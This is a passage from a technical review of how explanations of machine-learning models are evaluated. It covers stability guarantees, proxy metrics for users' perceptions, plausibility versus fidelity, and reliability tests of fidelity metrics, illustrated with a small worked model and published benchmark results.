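Unstable explanations are easier to manipulate. Yeh and colleagues cite attacks that make changes to an image that people cannot see but that significantly alter its saliency map. A person who controls the input could use such an attack to hide what the model relied on. Poor consistency also lets the person who runs the explanation method pick whichever version suits their interests, as Stradiotti and colleagues note. For example, a lender could rerun LIME until the applicant's postcode drops off the list of important features.

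Continuity gives no protection against fairwashing, because a manipulated model can have smooth explanations that consistently name the wrong feature.

Another argument is that a doctor who sees many explanations can form a general idea of the model only if what she learns from one patient applies to similar ones. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give a version of this argument, saying that people should be able to use an explanation to predict the model's behaviour nearby, but they did not test it on people. The constant explanation limits this argument too, because it would be very easy to learn but would teach the doctor nothing about the model.

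Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing, which averages the explanations of many points around x, can improve both continuity and fidelity. On images of handwritten digits, it reduced the gradient's maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They report an improvement on both metrics for every method and dataset, but their table includes some ties. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, for instance, the gradient's sensitivity stayed at 1.15 while its infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94.

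*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad is continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of at most the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the noise. More noise therefore gives a stronger guarantee. The same limit holds for C-LIME, a continuous version of LIME, and it does not depend on the number of features.

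A single ReLU unit shows how smoothing can give the wrong slope at the input being explained. With σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad's limit is 5, while the plain gradient has no limit. At an input of −0.01, the unit outputs 0 and its slope is 0. About 46% of the noisy copies fall on the positive side, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad reports 0.46, which describes the neighbourhood fairly but is wrong for the input itself. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that the real tension is between fidelity at x and fidelity averaged over the surrounding inputs, and that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed.

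### Guarantees for selected features

In some recent work, "stability" instead means that the model's prediction from a rationale alone (the set of selected features) stays the same when more features are added. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) test for this property in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. In their example, LIME selects parts of a photograph that are enough for an image classifier to recognize a loggerhead sea turtle, but adding three more parts changes the prediction to "coral reef".

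A rationale is "hard stable" up to q features if adding any q or fewer features leaves the prediction unchanged. Checking this exactly requires trying every combination of added features, which quickly becomes impractical. Earlier guarantees avoided this by replacing the model with a smoothed version, which averages the original model's predictions over copies of the input with features randomly removed. Those guarantees apply only to the smoothed model, which is usually less accurate, and the q they guarantee tends to be much smaller than the true value.

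Jin and colleagues instead measure "soft stability", the share of possible additions that leave the prediction unchanged. In the small model, suppose a score of at least 5 means high risk, and the rationale is x1 alone, which gives 4, or low risk. Adding nothing or adding x3 leaves the score at 4, but adding x2 raises it to 6, or high risk. The stability rate for q = 1 is therefore 2/3. For q = 2, adding both features is also possible and gives 8, again high risk, so the rate falls to 1/2.

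For larger models, they estimate the rate from random additions. To be within ε of the true rate, except with probability p, the number of samples N must satisfy

N ≥ ln(2/p) / (2ε²).

With ε and p both at 0.05, this takes 738 samples, regardless of how many features the model has. If 59 sampled additions all preserve the prediction, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of all additions would change it. Jin and colleagues present this as a certificate of hard stability, but it is weaker than the definition, which allows no exceptions.

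The method works on the original model without smoothing. The paper finds that mild smoothing helps, however, and proves that if each feature is kept with probability λ, the gap between the guaranteed rate and 1 is multiplied by λ. With λ = 0.75, a guarantee of 0.6 becomes 0.7.

Like the continuity metrics, the stability rate has a useless optimum. A rationale that includes every feature always scores 1 because there are no features left to add. The rate also compares predictions with the prediction from the rationale alone, which may differ from the prediction for the full input. In the example above, x1 alone gives low risk, while the patient's full record gives high risk. The certificate covers only one rationale for one input, so a patient with nearly the same record could receive a completely different rationale with an equally good certificate.

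## Metrics that stand in for users' perceptions

Fidelity metrics compare an explanation with the model, and stability metrics compare it with other explanations, so neither involves a reader. The seven perceived qualities concern the reader by definition, yet Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list formulas for four of them. They took these formulas from earlier reviews, which had collected them from papers that often had other purposes. Each formula replaces the reader's judgement with a property a computer can check, so it works only if that property correlates with the judgement.

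### Explanation power

Explanation power is how well the selected causes help the user understand the model's reasons. A researcher could ask hospital staff whether the listed features helped them see why the model predicted a readmission. The inventory replaces this question with the sensitivity axiom, which it credits to a 2019 survey by Carvalho and others. But Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had proposed the axiom in 2017 as a requirement for attribution methods, when they introduced integrated gradients. If an input and the baseline differ in only one feature, and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must get non-zero importance.

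The plain gradient can break this rule. Suppose a model has one feature, and its output rises with that feature up to a value of 1 and then stays flat. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so a reader would conclude that the model's only feature does not matter.

The strict axiom doesn't constrain explanations of the small model f(x) = 4x1 + 2x2 + 2·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), because all three features differ from the baseline of zeros. A looser version requires a non-zero value for any feature whose change alone alters the output. Resetting any one of the three features to zero lowers the output, so the requirement applies to all three. Explanations A (4, 3, 1) and B (4, 4, 2) meet it. The list (4, 2, 0), which comes from adding each feature alone to the baseline, fails because it gives x3 a value of zero.

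Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose a score based on a similar idea. They count the features that affect the output but have zero importance, plus those that don't affect it but have non-zero importance. A and B both get a perfect score of 0, while (4, 2, 0) gets 1. But they test each feature's effect with the others held fixed, which makes the score unreliable when one feature can replace another. In the earlier model where either of two features is enough for an output of 1, changing one alone has no effect when both are present. The Shapley values (½, ½) therefore get the worst possible score of 2, while the list (0, 0), which gives the reader no reasons, gets a perfect 0.

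The axiom would indicate explanation power only if users understood the model's reasons whenever every influential feature had a non-zero value, which is implausible. The list (0.01, 0.01, 7.98) satisfies the axiom for the small model but describes the model very badly. A list of 200 non-zero values can also satisfy it, but few doctors would read the list, and if the display shows only the top three values, they can't see most of the ones that made it pass. A failure is more informative than a pass, because users can't learn about an influential feature from an explanation that gives it no importance. The axiom is therefore a weak test of fidelity and has little to do with perception.

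A score based on the original axiom would also be useless in the structural equation model that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues want to fit. Exact Shapley values with a fixed baseline always satisfy the axiom, so every patient's explanation in the readmission study would get the same score, and a constant score can't account for any of the variation in the staff's answers.

### Form of cognitive chunks

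Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks", such as single pixels or named parts of an object. The form of a chunk is its meaning and structure. A researcher would ask users whether each chunk stands for one thing they recognize.

The metric is covariate homogeneity, a name that Nauta and colleagues gave to a family of calculations they found in 24 papers. These calculations measure how consistently a feature in the explanation represents a concept that people chose in advance. With photographs of birds, for example, annotators outline the beak, wings and tail, and the researcher compares those outlines with the regions that the explanation treats as one unit. A common measure is the intersection over union,

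IoU = |R ∩ P| / |R ∪ P|,

where R is the explanation's region and P the annotated part. If R has 100 pixels, the wing has 80 and they share 60, the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. When the explanation groups image patches into clusters, the researcher can instead compute purity. If 90 of the 100 patches in a cluster show beaks, its purity is 0.9.

Other versions apply to models that represent an image as a short list of numbers and can generate images from that list. The researcher changes one number, keeps the rest fixed, and checks whether only one recognizable property of the image changes, such as a person's smile.

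A high score predicts favorable answers from users only if they share the annotators' concepts and recognize them in the display. A unit that matches the left ventricle in every heart scan is perfectly homogeneous but may mean nothing to the patient.

The metric is even less useful for tables of patient data. Each piece of the explanation is a column with a fixed meaning, so "age" and "red cell distribution width" are equally homogeneous, although most patients know only the first. Nauta and colleagues list prototypes, heatmaps and several other explanation types that the metric is mainly used for, but not ordinary feature importance. In the readmission example, the score could not show which features the staff would find meaningful.

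The name "homogeneity" can also be misleading, because Subhash and colleagues use it for whether a property such as fidelity has the same value across groups of people, for instance men and women. Their usage concerns fairness and is unrelated to whether users recognize the pieces of an explanation.

### Information expectedness

To find out how much an explanation surprised a doctor, a researcher could ask her whether it contained anything she did not expect. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues group plausibility, coherence with prior knowledge, and novelty, three ideas from the literature, under surprise. They place all three on one scale, from information the user already had to information so strange that the user dismisses it. Information can be both new to the user and plausible.

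One proxy, alignment with domain knowledge, compares the explanation with one that experts consider right. It is far more common than the other three proxies, and Nauta and colleagues cite more than 60 papers that use it. For images, researchers calculate the intersection over union (IoU) between the highlighted region and an outline of the object, or check whether the most important point falls inside the outline. For explanations in words, they use BLEU or similar scores to measure the overlap with a reference text. For feature attributions, they can correlate the importance values or ranks with those given by experts.

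Suppose a cardiologist expects x1 to matter most in the small model, then x2, then x3. The rank correlation with her ordering is 1 for explanation A and 0.87 for B, which has a tie between x1 and x2. The list (100, 3, 1) also scores 1, although a doctor who expected three factors of similar weight would find it very surprising.

When no expert explanation is available, some researchers use the output of an established XAI method as the reference. The score then doesn't measure agreement with anyone's expectations, and it depends on which method they choose. For the small model, the gradient gives (4, 4, 2), so B would agree with it perfectly, but A would score higher against exact Shapley values.

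Even good expert annotations represent the expectations of particular people. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on large language models' explanations of their own outputs, criticizes comparisons with a human explanation because they ignore differences in expertise and the possibility of several valid explanations. For example, one doctor might attribute a readmission to previous visits and age, and another to previous visits and living alone. An explanation that names the second pair has an overlap of 1/3 with the first doctor's list and 1 with the second's, for an average of 2/3. A researcher who allows several valid explanations might instead use the best match, which is 1, but the explanation may still surprise the first doctor.

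Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and with the participant's cultural background. A fixed annotation gives the explanation the same score regardless of either.

Users can have expectations about the model as well as the subject. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines plausibility as agreement with the user's understanding of how the model works, whereas most alignment scores use knowledge of the subject. The two can differ. For example, a doctor who has used the readmission model for a year may have learned that it relies on the patient's room number. She would then expect the room number in the explanation, although no medical textbook would support it.

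Even if the annotations match the user's expectations, the highest score may not be the best result. High alignment means little surprise, and Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that people find coherent information easier to understand but are less curious about an explanation that adds nothing to what they know. A researcher can therefore measure surprise by reversing the alignment scale, but knowing whether doctors will pay attention to the explanation requires some idea of how much surprise is too much, which the formula doesn't provide.

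### Relevance to the task

Relevance to the task is how much an explanation helps the user do the task. In medicine, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues interpret it as whether staff can act on the explanation, given the patient's state. A researcher would ask staff directly whether the explanation helped them decide what to do next.

One proposed metric is pragmatism, which Nauta and colleagues found in two papers, by Pawelczyk and others and by Rawal and Lakkaraju. It measures how hard it would be for the person concerned to make the change that a counterfactual proposes. In a simple version, each feature i has a cost ci per unit, and the total for changing x into z is

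cost = Σ ci · |zi − xi|.

Suppose a rejected loan applicant could be accepted by earning 5,000 more a year or by owing 2,000 less. If each thousand has a cost of 1 for income and 2 for debt, the first route costs 5 and the second costs 4, so the second is more pragmatic. A route that requires her to be three years younger has infinite cost. The inventory also lists "attribute costs", which it credits to a review by Vilone and Longo.

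This is the most sensible of the four proxies when the user wants to change the outcome and the metric correctly reflects how hard each change is for her. Researchers usually have to estimate this difficulty from general knowledge of the field, but an extra 5,000 a year is a small step for some applicants and impossible for others. Some users also have other goals. A doctor deciding whether to discharge a patient may find age the most relevant feature, though nobody can change it. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to see features that a person cannot change, such as sex or race.

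The formula also needs a proposed change, and an ordinary feature attribution does not contain one. The values (4, 3, 1) show how much each feature contributed but not how far the applicant should change it. A researcher could calculate what share of the total importance belongs to features that a person can change, but that would be a new metric that assumes importance indicates where a change would help.

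Nauta and colleagues describe another way to evaluate explanations without users. In a simulated user study, the researcher writes a rule for how a user would act on an explanation and measures how well the rule works. Ribeiro and others, who introduced LIME, did this in two experiments. In one, they marked some features as untrustworthy, assumed that users would not want the model to rely on them, and tested whether the explanations revealed when a prediction depended on them. In the other, they trained two models with similar accuracy on validation data but different accuracy on test data, and checked whether the explanations could identify the better one.

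A simulated-user score comes closer to measuring relevance than a cost formula does because it depends on success at a task. But the simulated user reads every value and always follows the rule, whereas a real user may skip the list of values or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Length as a sign of effort

Size and contrast are properties of an explanation, but researchers often treat them as signs of how people will experience it. They assume that a short explanation takes users less effort, which users would otherwise report on a workload questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index. Nauta and colleagues trace the preference for short explanations to the limits of human cognitive capacity.

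The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of non-zero values, where fewer is better. Entropy also accounts for how the values are distributed, and was 1.41 bits for A and 1.52 for B. Subhash and colleagues credit this measure to Bhatt and others (2020), who use natural logarithms, which give 0.97 for A and 1.05 for B. Two papers can therefore report different entropies for the same explanation. Raising 2 to the entropy in bits gives the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy, which is easier to interpret. This is 2.65 for A and 2.87 for B.

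Gini sparseness uses the index that economists use for inequality of income. With the absolute importance values in increasing order, a1 ≤ … ≤ an,

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) · ai / (n · Σ ai).

It is 0 when all features are equally important and approaches 1 when one of many features has all the importance. It is therefore higher for more concentrated explanations, whereas entropy is lower.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's effective complexity is different because it uses the model. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features a researcher must hold fixed to keep the expected change in output below a chosen tolerance when the other features vary. In the following table, each unfixed feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the tolerance is an average absolute change of 1.5.

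| Explanation of the small model | Non-zero values | Entropy (bits) | Gini sparseness | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (4, 3, 1) | 3 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 2 |
| B: (4, 4, 2) | 3 | 1.52 | 0.13 | 2 |
| A reversed: (1, 3, 4) | 3 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 3 |
| All on x3: (0, 0, 8) | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 3 |

The last list is useless as a description of the model, yet it gets the best score on the first three metrics. Reversing A does not change its scores on those metrics, because they use only the numbers and ignore which feature each number belongs to. Effective complexity gives both bad lists the worst score. Varying x3 with x1 and x2 fixed changes the output by 1 on average, which is within the tolerance, but varying x1 with x2 and x3 fixed changes it by 2, which exceeds the tolerance.

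Gini sparseness also depends on how many features the model has. If the small model had seven more features that it ignored, A would gain seven zeros, and its Gini sparseness would rise from 0.25 to 0.775. The entropy would stay at 1.41, and a reader shown only the non-zero values would see the same three bars. Gini sparseness is therefore a poor guide to a reader's effort when the models have different numbers of features. Both metrics use absolute values, so (4, −3, 1) scores the same as (4, 3, 1), although the reader now has to weigh evidence against the prediction.

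These scores can indicate cognitive load only when the amount or spread of the numbers is the main source of effort, as when one display has five bars and another has 200. The clinicians in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* had trouble with axis labels and units, and no score computed from the values can detect those problems. Subhash and colleagues call the entropy measure convenient to compute but doubt that it always matches how people think of complexity.

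A user may also need an explanation that takes more effort. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who may not have time for a complicated description, with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The scientist can use her own knowledge to discard irrelevant features, but she cannot investigate a feature the explanation left out, so she may prefer the longer list even though it takes more work. In the small model, keeping only x1 reduces the entropy to 0 but omits half the output under explanation A.

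### Contrast between predicted classes

People often want to know why one thing happened rather than another, so researchers may treat contrast as a sign that people will understand an explanation. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues expect high contrastivity to increase explanation power. Users could report whether they understood why the model predicted pneumonia rather than heart failure.

The usual metric, target sensitivity, compares the explanations for two outputs. If the list for pneumonia is (5, 1, 0) and the list for heart failure is (0, 1, 5), the absolute differences sum to 10, a large distance for values of this size. According to Nauta and colleagues, Wagner and others use a stricter test. They explain the least likely class and count how often the explanation is not empty, reasoning that a class without evidence should have no highlighted features.

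But a doctor usually sees only the list for the predicted class. The value of 1 for the second feature looks like a reason for pneumonia, although the feature supports heart failure just as much. If the lists contain Shapley values, subtracting one from the other gives each feature's contribution to the difference between the two scores, here (5, 0, −5). This answers the doctor's question and shows that the second feature contributes nothing to the difference. Target sensitivity can therefore be high even when the explanation on the screen doesn't compare the two classes.

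Another metric, target discriminativeness, measures how well a second model can predict the class from the explanation alone. This is closer to what users do when they try to infer a prediction from its explanation, but the second model can use differences that people would miss. If every explanation for one class were (4, 3, 1.01) and every explanation for the other were (4, 3, 1.02), the second model could separate the classes perfectly, even though the explanations would look identical on a bar chart.

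### Plausibility and fidelity

Alignment with domain knowledge is the perception metric most easily mistaken for a measure of fidelity, because both compare an explanation with a "right" answer. That answer comes from the model when measuring fidelity and from people when measuring plausibility. The two can differ, for example when a readmission model relies mainly on one feature.

| The model relies on | The explanation names | Do doctors expect it? | Does it describe the model? |
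|---|---|---|---|
| Previous visits | Previous visits | Yes | Yes |
| Room number | Previous visits | Yes | No |
| Previous visits | Room number | No | No |
| Room number | Room number | No | Yes |

An alignment score is the same for the first two rows and for the last two. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes this to such metrics using prior knowledge that is independent of the model. The model may rely on image textures or overfitted features that no expert would name. When the model relies on what experts expect, the metric gives reasonable results, so the flaw is easy to overlook.

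The classifier that recognizes boats by the water is an example of the last row. Nauta and colleagues mention another, a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

A doctor who sees a room number in an explanation can't tell whether the model is flawed or the explanation method made a mistake. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) therefore recommends keeping both human judgement and human annotations out of tests of fidelity. One reason it gives is that an explanation should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. Annotations reflect what the model should have done, which is a poor guide to what it did when it was wrong.

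This objection rules out using alignment as a fidelity score, but not using it to replace a question about whether the explanation was expected. The doctor would also answer "yes" in the first two rows. If the score predicts her answer, it works as a proxy, though the researcher still has to measure fidelity separately.

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) defines alignment and fidelity separately. Alignment is how far the salient features are consistent with prior knowledge. Fidelity is an "F-score", the share of altered inputs near x for which the explanation, used as a simple model, gives the same or nearly the same output as the real model. For the small model, the altered inputs could be the seven ways of resetting one or more features. Explanation A predicts the output exactly for three of them and B for five, so with a small tolerance their F-scores are 3/7 and 5/7. The cardiologist's ranking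 favoured A. The two measures therefore rank A and B in opposite orders, and averaging them into one quality score would hide this.

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) gives plausibility a larger role. It treats intelligibility and fidelity as independent, but argues that people need plausibility to make sense of an explanation, so they cannot find an implausible one intelligible. The room number is a difficult case for this view because a doctor can immediately understand that the model uses it and still find that absurd. A defender could reply that she has not made sense of the explanation until she learns, say, that the highest room numbers belong to intensive care. Plausibility would then depend on what else she knows, which a fixed set of annotations does not capture.

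The case in the second row of the table is the most dangerous. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability* warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive users about how the model behaves. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. People explain things for several purposes, including to teach, assign blame and persuade, and the paper argues that plausibility is an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation.

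The warning has practical consequences because Nauta and colleagues suggest using evaluation metrics as training objectives. If developers train the model itself to rely on medically sensible features, higher alignment can reflect a real improvement. If they adjust only the explanation method, they can raise the score by showing previous visits whether or not the model uses them. Many papers' evaluations would not reveal the difference. Among the papers introducing an XAI method that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 73 evaluated only one property quantitatively, often agreement with prior knowledge.

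### The case for using the proxies

The best argument for these metrics is practical. A small change in the settings of an explanation method can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than a hospital's staff could rate. A formula can score them all overnight, and another group can repeat the calculation with the same data and settings. User studies are harder to replicate, and Nauta and colleagues also report concerns about poor pay on the online platforms where many researchers recruit participants. Each question that a study can drop also saves busy clinicians time.

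Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose a modest use that fits these advantages. Their metrics would help researchers choose a small set of explanations to show to participants, but would not replace user studies. Subhash and colleagues also suggest checking computable properties to find promising methods before paying for studies with people. For this purpose, a size score doesn't have to predict anyone's workload accurately, as long as researchers can use it to exclude the list with 200 non-zero values. If they exclude a good explanation by mistake, the study loses one candidate.

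Replacing study participants with size and alignment metrics would preserve a bias that critics often find in user studies. These critics say that participants prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, which puts methods that describe the model more accurately at a disadvantage. This is a good reason to measure fidelity by formula. However, a size metric gives higher scores to simple explanations by design, and an alignment metric gives higher scores to expected ones. Using these metrics instead of participants would also lose any objections that participants might have raised for other reasons.

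Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues suggest using metrics to shorten the questionnaire, which is more ambitious than using them for screening, but they left the validation of their proxies to later work. In their example, a researcher computes explanation power and form of cognitive chunks, and asks participants only about curiosity and understanding. In their readmission study, with exact Shapley values, a fixed baseline and ordinary columns of patient data, the metrics for the two computed qualities (the sensitivity axiom and covariate homogeneity) would give every patient's explanation the same perfect score. The researcher would therefore learn nothing about how the staff perceived either quality.

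## Whether the metrics measure what they claim to

The sensitivity axiom does what its definition requires, but it does not measure the staff's perceptions. Psychologists face the same problem when writing questionnaires and have two terms for what can go wrong.

### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measure's results. Construct validity is the degree to which the measure captures the concept it is named after. A "fidelity metric" that counted the letters in the feature names would be reliable, because it would return the same score every time, but it wouldn't measure fidelity. A metric whose scores vary at random is neither reliable nor valid. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. A reliability test can therefore rule out a metric, but it can't show that the metric is valid.

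Testing a metric's validity directly would require explanations known to be correct. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, call the lack of such explanations the "Challenge of Unverifiability". People can check a neural network's prediction against the true label, but they have no such reference for its explanation, or for a score computed from it. They can, however, change the input or the network by a known amount and see whether the score responds sensibly.

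Other evidence about validity is indirect. Two metrics for the same property should agree, which psychologists call convergent validity. A metric should also give a clearly better explanation a better score, and Shanklin and colleagues cite work by Chan and others that counts how often metrics rate faithful explanations above random ones. *XAI-Units* (2025) supplies known answers by pairing synthetic datasets with hand-built neural networks. Even then, the right importance values depend on how one divides features' joint effects among them, and *XAI-Units* does not claim to give a definitive ranking of explanation methods.

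### Tests borrowed from psychology

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied psychologists' reliability tests to fidelity metrics for images. They treated each image as an examiner and the metric's scores for the explanation methods as that examiner's marks. If the metric is reliable, the methods should rank in much the same order from one image to the next.

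They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and it classified 86% of the test images correctly. They then explained its output for all 10,000 test images with four methods, including a version of SHAP. An edge detector, which does not use the network at all, served as a control. They scored the resulting maps in three ways:

- the AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first, where a higher score is better;
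- the AOPC with the least relevant pixels removed first, where a lower score is better;
- the correlation between each pixel's importance and the fall in output when only that pixel changes.

A "removed" pixel took either the average colour of the dataset or a random colour. To measure agreement between images, they used Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An α of 1 means that every image ranks the methods in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The AOPC rows below are for 100 removed pixels out of 1,024.

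| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Average colour, without it | Random colours, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, partly because the edge detector scored badly consistently across images. Without the edge detector, the value fell to 0.37, which is the relevant figure for someone choosing between real explanation methods.

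A low α can have causes other than the metric. One explanation method may describe the network better on frogs and another on ships, and Tomsett and colleagues found that scores depended on the class of the image. They acknowledge that the effects of the network, the explanation method and the metric are very hard to separate. But the fall from 0.37 to 0.13 must come from the metric, because only the replacement colour changed.

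The metrics also gave conflicting results. For the SHAP maps, the single-pixel correlation was unrelated to the most-relevant-first score (0.00), and the correlation between these two metrics was at most 0.34 for any method. The two AOPC scores had a correlation of 0.77 for SHAP. A high score is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first but bad when the least relevant are, so if the published figure uses the raw scores, as it appears to, SHAP tended to do badly by one metric on the images where it did well by the other. A likely reason is that some predictions collapse whichever pixels are removed.

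The two versions of the AOPC also ranked the explanation methods in opposite orders. The edge detector was among the best when the least relevant pixels were replaced first. It gives low importance to large areas of one colour, such as sky, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information. A method can therefore get a good fidelity score by using general facts about photographs, without any information about the network.

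All these results come from one network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

### Disagreement in larger benchmarks

Later benchmarks used more networks. In 2023, Li, Du and colleagues, in *M4*, compared six explanation methods on nine image classifiers and five language models, using 5,000 photographs and a set of film reviews. They used five fidelity metrics. Two were infidelity and the average fall in output when the most important features go first. The other three work as follows:

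- **Area between curves** subtracts the output curve for removing the most important features first from the curve for removing the least important first.
- **Consensus** compares the explanation of one model with the average of the same method's explanations for many models.
- **Painted patches** requires training a new model on images where a visible patch reverses the label, and then checking whether the explanation finds the patch.

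The results for one image classifier, ResNet-50, include random and constant explanations as controls. The Grad-CAM method highlights broad regions of an image.

| Explanation | Most important first (high is good) | Area between curves (high) | Consensus (high) | Infidelity (low) | Painted patches (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | 3.015 | 0.072 |
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 | 0.078 |
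| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | **0.424** | **0.835** | 2.496 | **1.000** |
| Integrated gradients | **0.709** | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | **2.323** | 0.998 |

Each of the three real methods is best on at least one metric. A random explanation scores 0.599 when the features it ranks as most important are removed first, probably because removing pixels in any order soon ruins a photograph. Grad-CAM's score of 0.628 is only about a quarter of the way from the random score to the best method's. The area between curves avoids this problem because a random order and its reverse do equal damage on average. The painted patches separate the real methods from the controls but hardly distinguish between the real methods.

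Across all pairs of models and methods, the strongest correlation was −0.59, between infidelity and consensus. Lower infidelity is better, so the negative sign means that the two metrics agree. Area between curves had a correlation of 0.58 with consensus and −0.44 with infidelity. Even at the strongest correlation, one metric accounts for only about 35% of the variation in the other, so Li and colleagues are generous in calling these three metrics strongly correlated and suggesting that one could replace another. Most other pairs were more weakly correlated, and the most-important-first score had almost no correlation with either consensus (−0.01) or infidelity (−0.06).

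Agreement with the consensus score is also weak evidence of validity. An edge detector produces the same map for every model, so its map for one model would match the average perfectly and get the highest possible score. A method scores well if it gives similar explanations of different models, even if those models work differently.

Li and colleagues combined the metrics by standardizing the scores within each model and adding them up. Even on this total, no method did well on every model. Integrated gradients, for example, did well on two sizes of ResNet but not on a third.

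*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, an even larger benchmark from 2024, compares 17 explanation methods on 20 metrics across different architectures and input types, for a total of 7,560 combinations. It reports a high risk that conflicting metrics lead to unreliable rankings. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, also from 2024, found that the ranking can change greatly with the model, dataset or evaluation procedure. These studies extend Tomsett and colleagues' warning well beyond one small network, although M4 found that some fidelity metrics agree moderately.

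The disagreement matters more because the methods often give different explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The choice of metric therefore often determines which of several quite different explanations a user will see.

### Scrambling the model's weights

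In 2018, Adebayo and others proposed a test that does not depend on removing features. The researcher explains a prediction, replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, usually layer by layer starting at the output, and explains the same input again. An explanation that describes what the model learned should change, so if the two explanations are still very similar, the explanation method fails the test.

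Suppose scrambling turns the small model f(x) = 4x1 + 2x2 + 2·x2·x3 into

g(x) = x1 + 3x2 + 4·x2·x3.

At (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values change from (4, 3, 1) to (1, 5, 2). Their rank correlation is −0.5, so the method passes the check. The constant explanation, which always returns (4, 3, 1), has a correlation of 1 and fails, although it had a perfect score for continuity. An edge detector also fails.

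Passing the check means little by itself, because a method that returns random numbers passes by giving a different list every time. Failing is more serious, but it can also mislead. At the input (1, 0, 0), features x2 and x3 are already at their baseline, so any correct Shapley calculation gives them zero. The values are (4, 0, 0) before scrambling and (1, 0, 0) afterwards. Their ranks are identical, so an exact method fails the check. The same thing can happen with handwritten digits on a black background, where methods that multiply the gradient by the input can give importance only to the pixels of the digit. Fel and colleagues noticed a related effect in their own scores, which were better for these methods because the input dominated the product.

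Hedström and colleagues cite four papers that found confounding factors of this kind in the check. In one of them, Binder and others (2022) criticize randomizing the network from the output downwards. When only the top layers are random, the lower ones still contain what the network learned about edges and textures, so some similarity between the explanations before and after randomization may be correct. The similarity measure also affects the result. A noisy explanation differs from any other, so a method can pass because it is noisy.

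Several fixes address these problems. Randomizing the whole network at once removes the dependence on layer order. Averaging explanations over slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them makes it harder for an explanation to pass because of noise alone. Another version drops the similarity measure and checks whether the explanation's entropy rises after randomization, on the assumption that a random network spreads importance more evenly. That assumption can only describe a tendency in large networks. In the small model, the entropy falls from 1.41 to 1.30 bits after scrambling, so exact Shapley values would fail this version too.

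### Good fidelity to a bad model

Randomization checks require an explanation to change when the model changes, while fidelity requires it to keep matching the model. A 2020 experiment by Fel and colleagues shows the difference. They took ResNet-50 networks trained on photographs and added noise to the weights in 5%, 10% and 30% of the layers. They also trained networks on data with 5%, 10% or 30% of the labels wrong. For each network, they computed the faithfulness correlation by repeatedly setting a random 15% of the image to zero, then averaged it over 10,000 test images.

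The fidelity scores barely changed, even for the most degraded networks. MeGe and ReCo, the two scores that compare explanations from separately trained networks, fell as degradation increased.

A fidelity metric should measure how well an explanation describes the model, even if the model predicts poorly. For single removals in the small model, the Shapley values had a faithfulness correlation of 0.94. For the scrambled model g, removing the features one at a time lowers the output by (1, 7, 4), and the correlation with the new Shapley values is 0.96. The scrambled model may be useless for predicting readmissions, but the new Shapley values describe it just as well as the old ones described the small model. Using the old explanation (4, 3, 1) for the scrambled model would lower the correlation to −0.33.

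An explanation can be faithful even when the model it explains is bad. Fel and colleagues treat this as a limitation of using fidelity as the only criterion, since a trustworthy explanation also needs a model that has learned something general. For an auditor, it is an advantage, because only a faithful explanation can reveal that a model is bad. The hospital still has to measure the model's accuracy separately.

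### Ignoring noise and reacting to disruption

Hedström and colleagues combined several of these ideas in MetaQuantus, a framework for testing the metrics themselves. A metric's scores should barely change under a minor disturbance, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, but should change strongly under a disruptive one, which changes the class. The disturbance is noise that is either added to the pixels or multiplied with the network's weights. The suggested spread of the weight noise is 0.001 for minor disturbances and 2.0 for disruptive ones.

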